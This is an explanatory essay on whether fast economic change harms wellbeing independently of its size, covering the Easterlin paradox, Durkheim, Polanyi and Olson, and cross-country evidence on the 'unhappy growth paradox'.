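# Does the speed of economic change harm wellbeing apart from its size?

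## What would it mean for the speed of change to do harm, and how could anyone tell?

The speed of economic change is how fast a country's income, industries and ways of working change. The *Growth Report*, a study of long economic booms, lists 13 economies that have grown by an average of 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. At that pace, output almost doubles every decade. Most of today's rich countries took far longer to grow as much. Social scientists have written a lot about the size of such changes, including whether richer people are happier and how losing a job affects people. Whether a fast change does more harm than a slow one of the same size is a separate and harder question.

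The distinction between the size and speed of change has started to come up in discussions of artificial intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, said in a talk at Stanford that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster" (quoted in McDowell 2026). This is a forecast about both size and speed, and someone could welcome one and dread the other.

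### Level, growth, restructuring and collapse

A country's *level* of income is how rich it is at a given date, usually measured as GDP (the value of what it produces in a year) per person. Its *growth rate* is the yearly percentage change in that figure. A country can be rich and stagnant or poor and growing fast, so contentment among people in rich countries is no evidence that people find fast growth pleasant.

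*Restructuring* is the movement of jobs, firms and ownership between industries or sectors. It nearly always accompanies fast growth. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, describes the movement of people between places and sectors as the essence of such growth. According to the essay, a fast-growing economy changes dramatically in five years and is barely recognisable after fifteen, and China's cities were taking in some 13 million newcomers a year. But restructuring can be just as fast when total income stays the same. If a region's mines close and its warehouses hire the same number of people at the same pay, GDP hardly changes, but thousands of workers have to start again in a new trade.

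A fall in output is different because people lose income as well as stability. O'Connor (2026) reports in *The Easterlin Paradox* that happiness typically drops in recessions and recovers slowly. The likely reason is loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. An economy that shrinks by a third in a few years has changed fast, but the misery that follows is not evidence against fast growth. Researchers still argue about the former Soviet countries in large part because these countries went through rapid restructuring and a collapse in output together in the early 1990s.

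### The same destination by two routes

The *speed effect* is the difference in wellbeing between reaching the same economic outcome quickly and reaching it slowly. Suppose two countries start at $5,000 per person and both stop growing at $20,000. One grows by 7 percent a year and gets there in about 20 years, while the other grows by 3.5 percent a year and takes about 40.

Comparing the two countries only when each reaches the final income level leaves out the decades that people in the slower one spend poorer. After 20 years, their income is about $10,000 each, half that of people in the faster country. Over the full 40 years they forgo roughly $180,000 per person, or nine years of income at the final level. Some of that money would have paid for clinics, schooling and better housing. We therefore need to know both whether speed does harm and whether that harm is greater than the benefit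 of the extra income.

Suppose a town will lose 10,000 jobs, either within two years or over twenty. If each lost job does the same damage regardless of when it goes, losing them quickly only makes the damage happen sooner. Speed matters in its own right if each lost job does more damage when thousands of others disappear around the same time.

### What counts as harm

Much of the evidence comes from asking people how they are. *Life satisfaction* is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The Gallup World Poll, which surveys people in more than 150 countries, uses a question called the Cantril ladder. Respondents say which step of an imaginary ladder they are on, from 0 for the worst possible life for them to 10 for the best. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) reports an average answer of 5.5 between 2009 and 2019. It also finds that doubling a person's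 income goes with a rating only about 0.3 points higher, so differences that look tiny on this scale can be important.

The rating is weak because it depends on the standard each person has in mind, and that standard can change. Someone whose pay has doubled while the neighbours' pay tripled may report no improvement. O'Connor notes that the ladder's wording may also bring power and wealth to mind more than a plain question about satisfaction does, which could tie its results more closely to GDP. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for statistics offices from an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns that people give higher ratings over the telephone than face to face, and that web surveys tend to produce lower ones. A country that moved its survey online during a boom could therefore record a fall in satisfaction that never happened. The guide also advises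 against asking about income just before asking for the rating.

*Daily emotion* is how people felt over a short, recent period, usually the day before, such as happy, worried, sad or calm. Measuring it depends less on memory and broad comparisons, but misses how people judge their lives overall. A farmer's son who takes a factory job in a distant city may feel lonely most evenings and still rate his life two steps higher on the ladder.

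Questionnaires on *depressive symptoms*, such as the CES-D (the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale), are meant to detect more persistent low moods. In an annex to its guide, the OECD (2025) explains that mental-health questionnaires usually ask about the past two or four weeks because nearly everyone has bad days, whereas lasting low moods suggest a risk of illness. A high score is not a clinical diagnosis. A population can also become less content with life without many people becoming depressed.

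Suicide and death rates avoid the problem of shifting standards, since they count events instead of opinions. But suicide is rare, so its rate is a poor measure of how most people are doing. It also depends on how officials classify uncertain deaths and how easily people can get pesticides or guns. Overall death rates can mislead because they may fall during a recession. *Lives versus Livelihoods*, by Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, compares American areas that the Great Recession of the late 2000s hit harder or less hard. It estimates that a rise in unemployment as large as that recession's cut the yearly age-adjusted death rate by 2.3 percent, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. A recession can therefore make people less satisfied and also less likely to die, so a researcher who looked only at deaths would judge it good for wellbeing.

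*Social trust* is the share of people who say that most people can be trusted. Villagers may take "most people" to mean their neighbours, while people in a large city may think of strangers on a train. The figure could therefore fall as people move to cities, even if nobody became more suspicious of anyone in particular.

Statistics on marriage, divorce and births record what people do, but the same act can reflect higher or lower wellbeing. Divorce rises when strain breaks up marriages, but also when women earn enough to leave bad ones, and it can fall in a slump because couples cannot afford two homes. Fewer marriages may reflect expensive housing or freedom from family pressure. The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age lasted through her life. It drops when women put off having children, even if they end up with just as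 many. Rapid change might make people wait, so a low rate during a boom can partly reflect delayed births.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but a country that grows richer does not reliably become happier. The usual explanations are that people get used to what they have and that they compare themselves with others, whose incomes are rising too. Growth may also have harmful effects, such as pollution or weaker ties between people, that cancel its benefits. Researchers still dispute whether the pattern is real. O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin, argues that the test must use long-run trends, and that on those trends growth and happiness have no meaningful link even in poorer countries. Oparina and colleagues followed countries from year to year between 2009 and 2019.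 They found that growth went with rising wellbeing in the world as a whole and in low-income countries. They found no significant link in rich countries, but their estimates there were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Eleven years is also a short time in which to tell a trend from a business cycle. The two sides' estimates of the size of the effect are closer than their conclusions suggest. O'Connor says that, even on the largest estimate from his work with Easterlin, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point. A century of that extra growth multiplies income by 2.7, and the worldwide estimate from Oparina and colleagues implies that the same increase in income would raise wellbeing by less, about 0.6 points.

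The paradox does not settle whether speed does harm. If growth and happiness are unrelated in the long run, income and speed may both have no effect on happiness, or income may help and speed may hurt by roughly the same amount. A chart of growth against happiness would look the same in either case, but the two cases have opposite implications for whether to slow a change down.

The dispute does affect how large a speed effect would have to be for slower growth to be better. In the invented example, people in the faster country are about twice as rich after 20 years. That would raise their life ratings by about 0.4 points on the ladder, according to the worldwide estimate from Oparina and colleagues. The strain of speed would have to lower the average person's rating by more than that to make the slower country happier in that year. In the same Gallup data, unemployed people rate their lives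 0.45 points lower than otherwise similar people with the same income, so speed would have to hurt the whole population about as much as unemployment hurts the unemployed. But if O'Connor is right that the extra income brings no lasting happiness, even a mild strain would be enough.

### Why speed is hard to isolate

When a country's economy changes fast, other things change fast too. For this reason, O'Connor sets aside the rise in life satisfaction alongside GDP in South Africa and Russia. South Africa was ending apartheid and Russia was leaving communism, and either change could have affected how people viewed their lives, whatever the growth rate. A related problem is that happiness surveys in Slovenia and a dozen other formerly communist countries began after the collapse. They cover only the recovery, when fast growth partly meant regaining what people had lost.

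Migration changes who answers wellbeing surveys in each place. In a fast-growing country, young people move from the countryside to cities, where they may compare themselves with richer neighbours, and the villages they left grow older. Average reported wellbeing in both places can shift even if no individual's feelings change.

Inequality is hard to adjust for because it may be part of the harm. According to the Hoover Institution essay, incomes spread apart in a boom because the people who move first into productive industries pull ahead. If speed caused the inequality, comparing fast-growing and slow-growing economies with the same inequality hides some of the damage that speed did. Without that adjustment, a researcher may blame speed for the effects of inequality that had another cause, such as a tax reform. Oparina and colleagues face the same problem with health, freedom, social support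 and other social conditions. Across countries, the link between national income and wellbeing shrinks by over 40 percent when they adjust for these conditions, but their data cannot show whether income produced the conditions or merely accompanied them.

Fast-growing countries also tend to start poor. If two countries have the same income today, the one that grew faster over the past decade must have been poorer ten years ago, so any comparison of their growth also compares how poor they used to be. Older people in the faster-growing country grew up with less food, less schooling and worse medicine, and that can affect their health and mood decades later.

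There are also very few cases. The *Growth Report* lists 13 economies, and the Hoover essay, with almost the same cut-off, lists 11, eight of them in East and South-East Asia. Those eight have much in common besides speed, including a heavy reliance on exports and perhaps habits in how people answer surveys. A dozen countries are too few to adjust for all of that at once.

### What a good test would look like

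The most convincing evidence would come from places in one country that started out alike, went through the same change at different speeds, and ended up in the same position. Because they would share a government, a currency and a language, much of what confuses comparisons between countries would be removed. The places need to end up in the same position because if one town loses half its factory jobs quickly and another loses a tenth slowly, a gap in wellbeing may come from the number of jobs lost rather than the speed.

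Why some towns changed faster than others matters as much as how well the towns are matched. If governments close the weakest plants first, the fast towns were already in trouble, so their later unhappiness is weak evidence that speed did harm. A difference in timing that arose by accident would be far better evidence, such as an administrative rule that happened to reach one district years before the next. Researchers would then need to measure wellbeing before the change, during it and long after the slower place had caught up, to distinguish damage that fades in three years from damage that lasts a lifetime. They would also have to follow people who moved away, use several measures of wellbeing because a single one can mislead, and record the income that the slower places went without.

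No study does all of this, but a design for Russian factory towns comes unusually close. *Mortality in Transition* (Irdam, King and colleagues, 2016) paired towns that were alike on eight conditions, nearly all of them measured before the reforms, but whose main employers were privatised at different speeds. The paired towns may still have differed in how much was eventually privatised, because *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) counted a town as slow if less than half of the shares in its main enterprise were sold within two years, whether or not the rest were ever sold.

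## Why might fast change hurt people even when it makes them richer?

Most explanations of how speed could do harm start from the idea that an economy can change faster than something people rely on, but writers disagree about what that something is. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought it was people's sense of how much they could reasonably want. The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought it was their ability to find new work and homes, and the economist Mancur Olson thought it was the ranks and ties that gave them a place in society. These accounts lead to different predictions about who suffers and when, some of which have held up badly. There are also good reasons to think speed can make people better off.

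### Desires without limits

Durkheim (1897) argued in *Suicide* that financial crises raise suicides because they disrupt society, and that sudden booms should do so for the same reason. In Vienna, suicides rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874, when a crash was at its worst. Durkheim rejected poverty as the cause because suicides did not fall when life became cheaper. In 1850, Prussian wheat was at its lowest price for decades, yet suicides there rose by 13 percent. Very poor places, such as Ireland and Calabria in southern Italy, also had few suicides.

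The argument depends on a view of human wants. Hunger has a natural limit, but the desire for comfort, money and status does not. In ordinary times public opinion supplies the limit. A labourer, a clerk and a landowner each have a rough idea of how well someone in their position can expect to live, and most people are fairly content within those bounds. When wealth suddenly grows, the old bounds no longer fit, and people need time to settle on new ones. Until they do, nobody knows what is reasonable to want, and ambitions outrun even large gains. Durkheim's word for this lack of regulation was *anomie*. (The economist Claudia Goldin has a related idea about birth rates, in which family norms lag behind incomes.)

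Durkheim's evidence that booms raise suicide is weak. His main case is Italy after 1870, when the country had completed its unification and industry began to grow quickly. The suicide rate rose from an average of 29 per million in 1864–70 to 40.6 in 1877. But most of his figures for Italian prosperity come from later years. Steam power tripled between 1876 and 1887, and private wealth grew by about a fifth between the late 1870s and the late 1880s. The suicide rate rose by about 4.6 percent a year between 1871 and 1877. From 1877 to 1889, the number of suicides rose by only about 2 percent a year, without adjusting for population growth. So suicides rose fastest before most of the boom that Durkheim used to explain them. The newly unified state may also have been getting better at recording deaths.

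Durkheim's other well-known case is the Paris Exposition of 1889, a world's fair that brought money and business to the city. Paris had 567 suicides during the fair's seven months, compared with 517 in the same months of 1888 and 540 in 1890. If suicides happen independently of one another, two counts of this size would differ by 50 or more about one time in eight by chance. The full-year totals fit his theory less well: 836 in 1888, 878 in 1889 and 896 in 1890, so the year after the Exposition had the most. The fair also increased the number of people in Paris by drawing in workers and visitors. Durkheim admitted that the rest of France did not show the same pattern, and suggested that a political crisis around General Boulanger had held suicides down. If exceptions can be explained this way, it is hard to see what figures could have counted against his theory.

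An earlier fair, in 1878, looks like stronger evidence, though the season could explain some of the pattern. Suicides in France rose by 8 percent that year, slightly more than in the crash of 1882, and 86 percent of the increase fell within the fair's six months. But Durkheim himself found that suicides climb steadily from January to June and then decline (Jones 1986, *Suicide (1897)*), so the warmer half of the year would account for more than half of any increase.

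Later researchers tested the idea with better data. Albert Pierce used share prices to measure economic change and found that suicide among white men rose with the size of the change, whether prices went up or down, according to Jukkala and Mäkinen's *Suicide in Changing Societies* in Baltic Worlds. James Marshall and Robert Hodge then criticised Pierce's method and found that suicides rose when the economy worsened and fell when it improved. Western countries grew richer at an unprecedented pace between 1945 and 1975 without the increase in suicide that had accompanied industrialisation a century earlier. Jukkala and Mäkinen suggest this was because people and institutions had learned to expect change.

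Greenland is a better case for Durkheim. Its suicide rate rose from about 4 per 100,000 in 1971 to 128 in 1987, as a society of hunters and fishers adopted a Western way of life. The first peaks seem to have come in the regions that Western influence reached first. This pattern makes a coincidence less likely, but Greenlanders were losing much of their culture as well as gaining income. The 1971 rate is also based on only two deaths, because the population was so small.

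### Change that outruns adjustment

In *The Great Transformation*, a history of the rise of market economies, Polanyi (1944) argued that people often cannot choose the direction of economic change but can often choose its rate. A change that eventually brings benefits may still ruin people if they lose their livelihoods faster than they can find new ones. *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State*, a post from the Canadian research centre CIPS, describes this as one of Polanyi's less noticed ideas.

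Polanyi's example is enclosure in England between the 1490s and the 1640s. Landlords fenced in open fields and common land, and many turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool gave work to spinners and weavers in the countryside. But pasture employed fewer people than crops, and landlords pulled down the houses of those they no longer needed. How an evicted family fared depended on whether the new work arrived soon enough. He thought England avoided grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure and helped some of its victims.

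Polanyi does not measure either rate, and some of his own evidence counts against him. He concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have obstructed it seriously. Landlords got their servants onto juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. Polanyi replies that a law can slow a trend without stopping it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the Crown slowed enclosure.

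The idea is easier to test than the history. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* treats it as almost a mathematical model, in which the harm depends on how fast the economy changes relative to how fast society adjusts. Suppose, for example, that an occupation has 100 workers and half the jobs will disappear. Each year 5 percent of the workers leave by choice, to retire or do something they prefer, and employers do not replace them unless they have to.

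If the jobs vanish over two years, about 10 people leave by choice and employers force out about 40. Over five years, about 23 leave by choice and employers force out 27. Over ten years, 40 leave by choice and employers force out 10. Over twenty years, about 64 of the original workers would leave by choice, so employers would not need to force anyone out and would have to recruit about 14 people for the remaining posts.

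All four cases destroy the same 50 jobs. The slow route prevents layoffs instead of just postponing them, because retirements and voluntary moves take their place. But stretching the change from twenty years to forty would not save anyone else from being forced out, because half the original workers have left after about 14 years. Taking two years instead of one would also help little, since employers would still force out 40 people, down from 45.

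The weak point in this calculation is the fixed 5 percent, because people leave by choice more often when other employers are hiring. Younger workers might also leave sooner if they can see the decline coming. The example also counts only layoffs, but twenty years in a shrinking trade could distress even people who keep their jobs. On the other hand, 40 people who lose their jobs within two years may all apply for the same few vacancies, so each may be out of work for longer than if they had lost their jobs one at a time.

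Polanyi and Durkheim would therefore expect a boom to hurt different people. On Polanyi's account, fast growth does little harm where people can easily retrain, move or retire, and the damage falls mainly on those who lose their livelihoods. Durkheim expected the winners to suffer too, and thought anomie probably affected employers more than their workers.

### The newly rich and the newly poor

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, Olson (1963) argued that rapid economic growth can destabilize poor countries politically, contrary to American officials and scholars who assumed that growth made them stable. In his account, rapid growth makes many people richer and many others poorer, and both groups become *déclassé*, meaning that they no longer fit the social class they came from. The newly rich lack the prestige or political power that used to go with money, and the newly poor have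 lost a standard of living they were used to. Growth also pulls people out of the villages, extended families, castes and guilds that once supported them and restrained their behavior.

Olson also argued that most people in a growing economy can become poorer in absolute terms. Suppose five households each earn $10,000. After a burst of growth, three earn $8,000, one earns $12,000 and one $24,000. Average income has risen by 20 percent, but the middle household's income has fallen by 20 percent. According to The American Interest's essay on Olson, also called *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, he gave two further reasons why living standards might fall. A country that invests heavily has less left to consume, and prices in a boom may rise faster than wages. But Olson acknowledged that the rich probably do most of the saving, and that some economists denied that wages lag behind prices.

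If most households do get poorer, though, their unhappiness comes from a loss of income that the national average hides, so it doesn't show that speed hurts people who are growing richer. Olson's argument bears on speed itself where it concerns the winners and people whose incomes held up but whose communities broke apart.

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, offer a plausible reason why people who grow richer may still be discontented. The old elite often still shuts them out of its clubs, marriages and offices, so they feel that they have not succeeded despite their wealth. They may stay disaffected for years, until the old social ranking fades.

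Olson was writing about political upheaval, and his argument may not apply to wellbeing, since people can be angry with their government and satisfied with their lives. His examples are also uneven. One is the growing Communist vote in Czechoslovakia during its boom in the 1950s, when, as an essay in The American Interest points out, the government controlled the elections. The same essay notes that very fast growth after 1945 made Japan and West Germany more stable. Olson himself thought his argument fitted traditional societies best, and fitted countries such as the United States and Australia least because their institutions had developed amid constant change. If he was right, the same growth rate should do more damage in a country's first boom than in later ones.

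### Rising aspirations and painful losses

A common explanation of the Easterlin paradox is that people's aspirations rise with their incomes. Whether this is a reason to fear fast growth depends on how people form those aspirations.

Suppose people compare their income with what they had three years ago. At 7 percent growth they are about 23 percent richer than they were then, and at 3.5 percent about 11 percent richer. The faster-growing country should then be more satisfied while its boom lasts, and lose that advantage when growth slows. Getting used to higher incomes therefore doesn't explain why fast growth would hurt people. For speed to hurt, aspirations have to rise faster than income, as they might if people see a neighbour's new flat and assume that they will soon own one. This is close to Durkheim's view, but it doesn't require a breakdown in shared rules. Surveys could test it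 directly by asking people what income they expect or feel they need.

During the Second World War, researchers found more frustration over promotion in the American Air Corps, where promotions were common, than in the Military Police, where they were rare. The usual interpretation is that frequent promotions made everyone expect one. Hirschman and Rothschild point out that the survey took place in 1944. They suspect that rapid promotions had raised morale earlier in the war, and that frustration set in once people stopped rising. They also doubt that runaway aspirations explain much of the discontent among people who have moved up in society, and think being shut out explains it better.

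Loss aversion could also turn fast change into harm, without any change in what people want. Imagine ten households in each of two towns. In one, every household gains $1,000. In the other, six gain $3,000 and four lose $2,000. Both towns gain $10,000 in total. But if each dollar lost hurts twice as much as a dollar gained pleases, the second town's gain feels like only $2,000. (Researchers have looked for the same asymmetry in national data on booms and recessions.)

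Speed matters here because general growth can hide a relative decline if the decline is slow. If falling demand for a trade lowers its pay by 2 percent a year while general growth raises all pay by 2 percent, its workers fall behind others but never take a pay cut. If the same total decline happens within two years, their pay drops. On this account, even very fast growth should harm only people whose own income or status falls.

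### Why speed might help

Hirschman and Rothschild compare a developing economy to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the cars in the right lane start to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up, even though they are still stuck, because they take it as a sign that their turn is coming. Through this *tunnel effect*, people who see friends and neighbours getting richer may feel better off before they have gained anything themselves.

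Their examples include a 1961 survey in the favelas, or shanty towns, of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half the residents said their own situation had worsened over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most said the growth of industry had benefited people like them, usually because it had brought jobs to friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians.

The hope does not last indefinitely. If only the right lane keeps moving, the drivers in the left lane decide that someone is cheating. Hirschman and Rothschild thought this reversal could come simply because time had passed, even without a slump, and that rulers would get little warning. When the gains go to one ethnic group, one region or foreigners, those left out may never feel hopeful. Fast growth might sustain hope by shortening the wait, but it might also widen the gap between groups more quickly.

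Some evidence suggests that people can take others' success as good news. Durongkaveroj (2018), in *Tolerance for Inequality*, reviews work by the economist Claudia Senik, who compared people's life satisfaction with the typical income of others like them. In Russia between 1994 and 2000, people were more satisfied when that income was higher. Senik later found the same pattern in the formerly communist countries of Europe and the opposite in Western Europe. This fits the idea that, in an unsettled economy, people treat a neighbour's pay as news about their own future. The Russian result is weaker evidence about fast growth, because Russia's economy was shrinking for much of that period. Durongkaveroj adds that many studies test only whether inequality goes with happiness, but the tunnel effect concerns the inequality that growth creates, and inequality can also rise without growth.

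A fast-growing economy also has more job openings. When new firms replace old ones, some people lose their jobs, but others find it easier to leave a bad employer or get work after a layoff. In terms of Polanyi's ratio, a boom can speed up adjustment as well as change. If plentiful vacancies raised voluntary departures in the earlier example from 5 to 10 percent a year, employers cutting half the jobs over two years would force out 31 people instead of 40. If they spread the cut over seven years, they would not need to force anyone out. The harm done by destroying jobs at a given speed could therefore depend heavily on whether the rest of the economy is hiring.

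Faster growth means fewer years of poverty and, for some, an earlier chance to leave home. Durkheim and Olson both worried about the loosening of old ties, but those ties could also do harm. Jukkala and Mäkinen describe research that links high suicide rates among women in rural China to forced marriages, abusive husbands and in-laws, and a lack of options. Rural suicide may have fallen during the boom of the 1990s, though some estimates show no overall fall. A drop among young women seems to account for much of any decline. The chance to leave could be one reason, but so could better schooling, medical care and living standards. A daughter who leaves for a factory job may be much happier, even though her parents are lonelier without her.

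### Telling the explanations apart

| Mechanism | Who should feel it most | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of limits on desire (Durkheim) | Winners as well as losers | Suicide rises in booms as well as slumps |
| Change outruns adjustment (Polanyi) | People who lose work or homes | Harm shrinks where people can easily change jobs, and slowing down stops helping past a certain point |
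| Loss of social place (Olson) | The newly rich and the newly poor | Harm is greatest in a traditional society's first boom |
| Aspirations run ahead of income | People who expect large gains | Satisfaction falls as expected or "needed" income pulls ahead of actual income |
| Loss aversion | People whose own income or status drops | A fast boom without losers does no harm |
| Tunnel effect (Hirschman and Rothschild) | People still waiting to gain | Others' success raises satisfaction at first, then lowers it if the wait goes on |
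| More job openings | Job seekers and people in bad jobs | Layoffs hurt less when other employers are hiring |
| Quicker escape | The very poor and people in oppressive homes | Those who leave gain the most, even if those left behind do not |

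## At the same income, are people in faster-growing countries less satisfied?

The simplest way to look for a speed effect is to compare countries that are equally rich today and see whether people are less satisfied in the ones that grew faster. In 2008, the first economists to do this with a worldwide survey found that they were, a result that became known as the *unhappy growth paradox*. But the result changes with the year of the survey. Even in years when people in faster-growing countries are less satisfied, this may be because they were poor until recently, not because growth upset their lives.

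### An unexpected result

In 2006 the Gallup World Poll asked people in 132 countries to rate their lives on the Cantril ladder. *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World* (Deaton, 2008) compared these ratings with GDP per person in the 123 countries that had income figures. Differences in GDP per person accounted for about 70 percent of the differences in average ratings. Each doubling of income was associated with a rating about 0.6 points higher, and the link was no weaker among rich countries.

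Deaton then added each country's growth from 2000 to 2003 to the calculation. At the same income, people in faster-growing countries were less satisfied, the opposite of what we would expect if people enjoy a rise in income until they get used to it. The coefficient on growth was −3.25, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.46, so chance alone would produce a link this strong only about 3 times in 100. The size of the link is less clear, because Deaton describes growth both as a yearly average and as the total change over the three years. An extra percentage point of growth a year went with a rating about 0.03 points lower if the coefficient refers to the yearly average, and about 0.1 points lower if it refers to the total.

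People in fast-growing countries were also less satisfied with their health. That link remained when Deaton adjusted for eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, where health satisfaction might be unusual for other reasons.

In the Inter-American Development Bank working paper *The Conflictive Relationship between Satisfaction and Income*, Lora and Chaparro (2008) found the same pattern in 130 countries and named it. The loss of satisfaction was greater in richer and more urban societies, which counts against Olson's view that growth does most damage in traditional ones. It was also greater in the material areas of life, which would be unexpected if growth hurt people mainly by breaking up families and villages, although people who lose secure jobs also have material reasons to be unhappy. People were also less satisfied when others in their social group earned more, so fast growth may have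 raised the standard by which they judged their own living conditions.

Inequality is another possible explanation. Gluzmann (2013), in *Bienestar subjetivo y crecimiento económico*, reproduced the 2006 results and then adjusted for income inequality in 84 countries. The coefficients on growth became more negative, and inequality had no clear link with satisfaction. But Gluzmann adjusted for how unequal each country was in 2006, not for how much more unequal it had become, so growth that widens income gaps could still be part of the explanation.

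### The countries that left communism

Twelve of the 20 fastest-growing economies in Deaton's data were in eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union, where people were among the least satisfied in the world. When Deaton left these countries out, the coefficient on growth was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

The unhappiness in these countries may have had little to do with how fast their economies grew between 2000 and 2003. Many were recovering from the collapse of the 1990s, which seems to have hurt older people most. Russians aged 15 to 19 rated their lives 5.95 on average, while those aged 65 and over rated theirs 4.28. Deaton suggests that older people may have been the most content with their old lives and could not expect to live long enough to see things improve. He also suspects that the international figures overstated incomes in all these countries, which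 would make people there look less satisfied for their income than they really were.

If this explanation is right, people in faster-growing countries should have been *more* satisfied at the same income in the 1990s, when the economies of many of these unhappy countries were shrinking. Gluzmann found this pattern when he repeated the comparison with the World Values Survey rounds from around 1990, 1996 and 2001, which asked people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10. He notes that the countries that were unhappy for their income around 2006 happened to be growing fast, though he does not single out the formerly communist ones.

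To make the results comparable, the table shows the difference in average rating associated with one extra percentage point of growth a year, among countries with the same income. The first five rows use Gluzmann's estimates, and the last three use later Gallup data.

| Survey | Countries | Growth over the previous | Difference in rating | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, about 1990 | 38 | 10 years | +0.12 | Borderline |
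| World Values Survey, about 1996 | 50 | 10 years | +0.18 | Yes |
| World Values Survey, about 2001 | 67 | 10 years | +0.15 | Yes |
| World Values Survey, about 2006 | 78 | 10 years | −0.11 | Yes |
| Gallup, 2006 | 123 | 10 years | −0.09 | Yes |
| Gallup, 2011 | 149 | 8 years | −0.05 | Yes |
| Gallup, 2019 | 148 | 8 years | −0.01 | No |
| Gallup, 2019 | 147 | 15 years | −0.06 | Yes |

Faster growth looks beneficial in 2001 and harmful in 2006, which would not happen if speed did the same harm everywhere. The set of countries changed between surveys, but question wording is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the two 2006 rows agree closely despite using different questions and samples. The later rows also fit the idea that the post-communist rebound is responsible. The link is negative for growth from 2003 to 2011, which includes the last years of that rebound, and disappears for growth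 from 2011 to 2019.

O'Connor reports that, among the 13 formerly communist countries first surveyed after the collapse, happiness did not recover faster where the economy grew faster.

### Fast growth or a poorer past?

The last row of the table is the strongest recent sign of a speed effect. The calculation first predicts each country's 2019 rating from the logarithm of its GDP per person. The slope is 0.75, so each doubling of income raises the predicted rating by about half a point on the ladder. The calculation then compares the gaps between actual and predicted ratings with each country's growth since 2004. Countries that grew faster tended to have lower ratings than predicted (a slope of −0.061), but growth accounts for only 3 percent of the variation in the gaps. Growth over the previous one or three years has no link with the gaps.

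The same method applied to nine regions of the United States also shows no link. That is weak evidence, because incomes in those regions are so similar that even the usual link between income and happiness does not appear.

The trouble with the 15-year result is that, at the same income today, the faster-growing countries used to be poorer. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let W be a country's average rating, Y(now) its present income, Y(then) its income k years ago, and g its growth in percentage points a year. The unhappy growth equation is:

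W = a + b × ln Y(now) + c × g

But growth is only the difference between two incomes, spread over k years:

g = 100 × [ln Y(now) − ln Y(then)] / k

Putting the second equation into the first gives:

W = a + (b + 100c/k) × ln Y(now) − (100c/k) × ln Y(then)

If c is negative, the weight on past income is positive. With b = 0.75, c = −0.061 and k = 15, present income has a weight of about 0.34 and income 15 years earlier has a weight of about 0.41. So among countries with the same present income, the data can be described equally well by saying that people are less satisfied where growth was faster or that they are more satisfied where incomes used to be higher.

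The relationship reverses if we compare countries with the same past income instead. Among countries that were equally rich in 2004, those that grew faster were more satisfied in 2019, by about 0.05 points for each extra percentage point of annual growth.

Past income could matter because many of the things that make life comfortable take decades to build. A family that has been well off for 30 years is more likely to have a paid-off house, savings and a pension than one that reached the same income last year. Similarly, a country that has been rich for decades is more likely to have good sewers, hospitals and schools than one that just became as rich. People's health could also depend on past income. When Deaton adjusted for how satisfied people were with their health, growth was no longer significantly linked to their life satisfaction.

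A long history of wealth might also coincide with other causes of happiness. O'Connor describes Easterlin's *head-start hypothesis*, which holds that the countries that industrialised first already tended to have strong institutions and more schooling, and later became the first to protect workers and build safety nets. On this view, those policies made people happier, rather than the early wealth itself.

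Deaton considered whether satisfaction depends on how long a country has been rich, but rejected this as an explanation of his result. His coefficients imply a negative weight on income in 2003 and a positive one on income in 2000. So among countries that were equally rich in 2000, those that then grew faster were less satisfied, which a longer history of wealth cannot explain. The argument is valid, but a negative weight on present income is hard to believe, because it means that people would have been more satisfied in 2003 if their country had been poorer that year. Countries' income rankings hardly change in three years, and Deaton says that he cannot determine from the data which year's income matters most. He adds that the results fit a model in which satisfaction depends on average income over a long period.

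Over 15 years both weights are positive, so that objection does not apply. But the estimate is imprecise. The reported significance level implies a 95 percent range of about −0.004 to −0.118 for the slope on growth, which puts the weight on past income between 0.03 and almost 0.8.

Errors in GDP figures could also produce a negative slope. Suppose statisticians overstate a country's present GDP by 15 percent but get the figure from 15 years earlier right. The country's growth will look almost one percentage point a year too high, and its people will look about 0.1 points less satisfied than its reported income predicts. An oil boom has a similar effect, even when GDP is measured correctly, if little of the money reaches households.

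If fast growth hurts people by eliminating their jobs or forcing them to move, the strain should be greatest soon afterwards, so growth over the past one or three years should go with lower satisfaction. In 2019 it did not. This favours the slow build-up of wealth over disruption as the explanation, but only slightly, because growth in any one year depends a lot on harvests, commodity prices and other temporary factors.

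### How large the cost would be

Suppose the whole 15-year slope reflects harm from the speed of growth. Two countries start with the same income, and one grows by 7 percent a year for 15 years while the other grows by 2 percent. The faster one ends up about twice as rich, which adds about 0.54 points to its average rating (0.75 times the logarithm of the income ratio). Growing five percentage points faster takes away about 0.31, so its people are still about 0.23 points more satisfied than those in the slower country.

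These are approximations, partly because of the two-step method. The first step attributes to income any effect of growth that is correlated with income, which biases the slope on growth towards zero. For instance, if income differences accounted for 10 percent of the variation in growth, estimating both effects together would give −0.068 instead of −0.061.

The gain from income used in this calculation is uncertain. With the smaller worldwide estimate from Oparina and colleagues, the net benefit would be only about 0.1 points, and if O'Connor is right about the Easterlin paradox, there would be a net loss.

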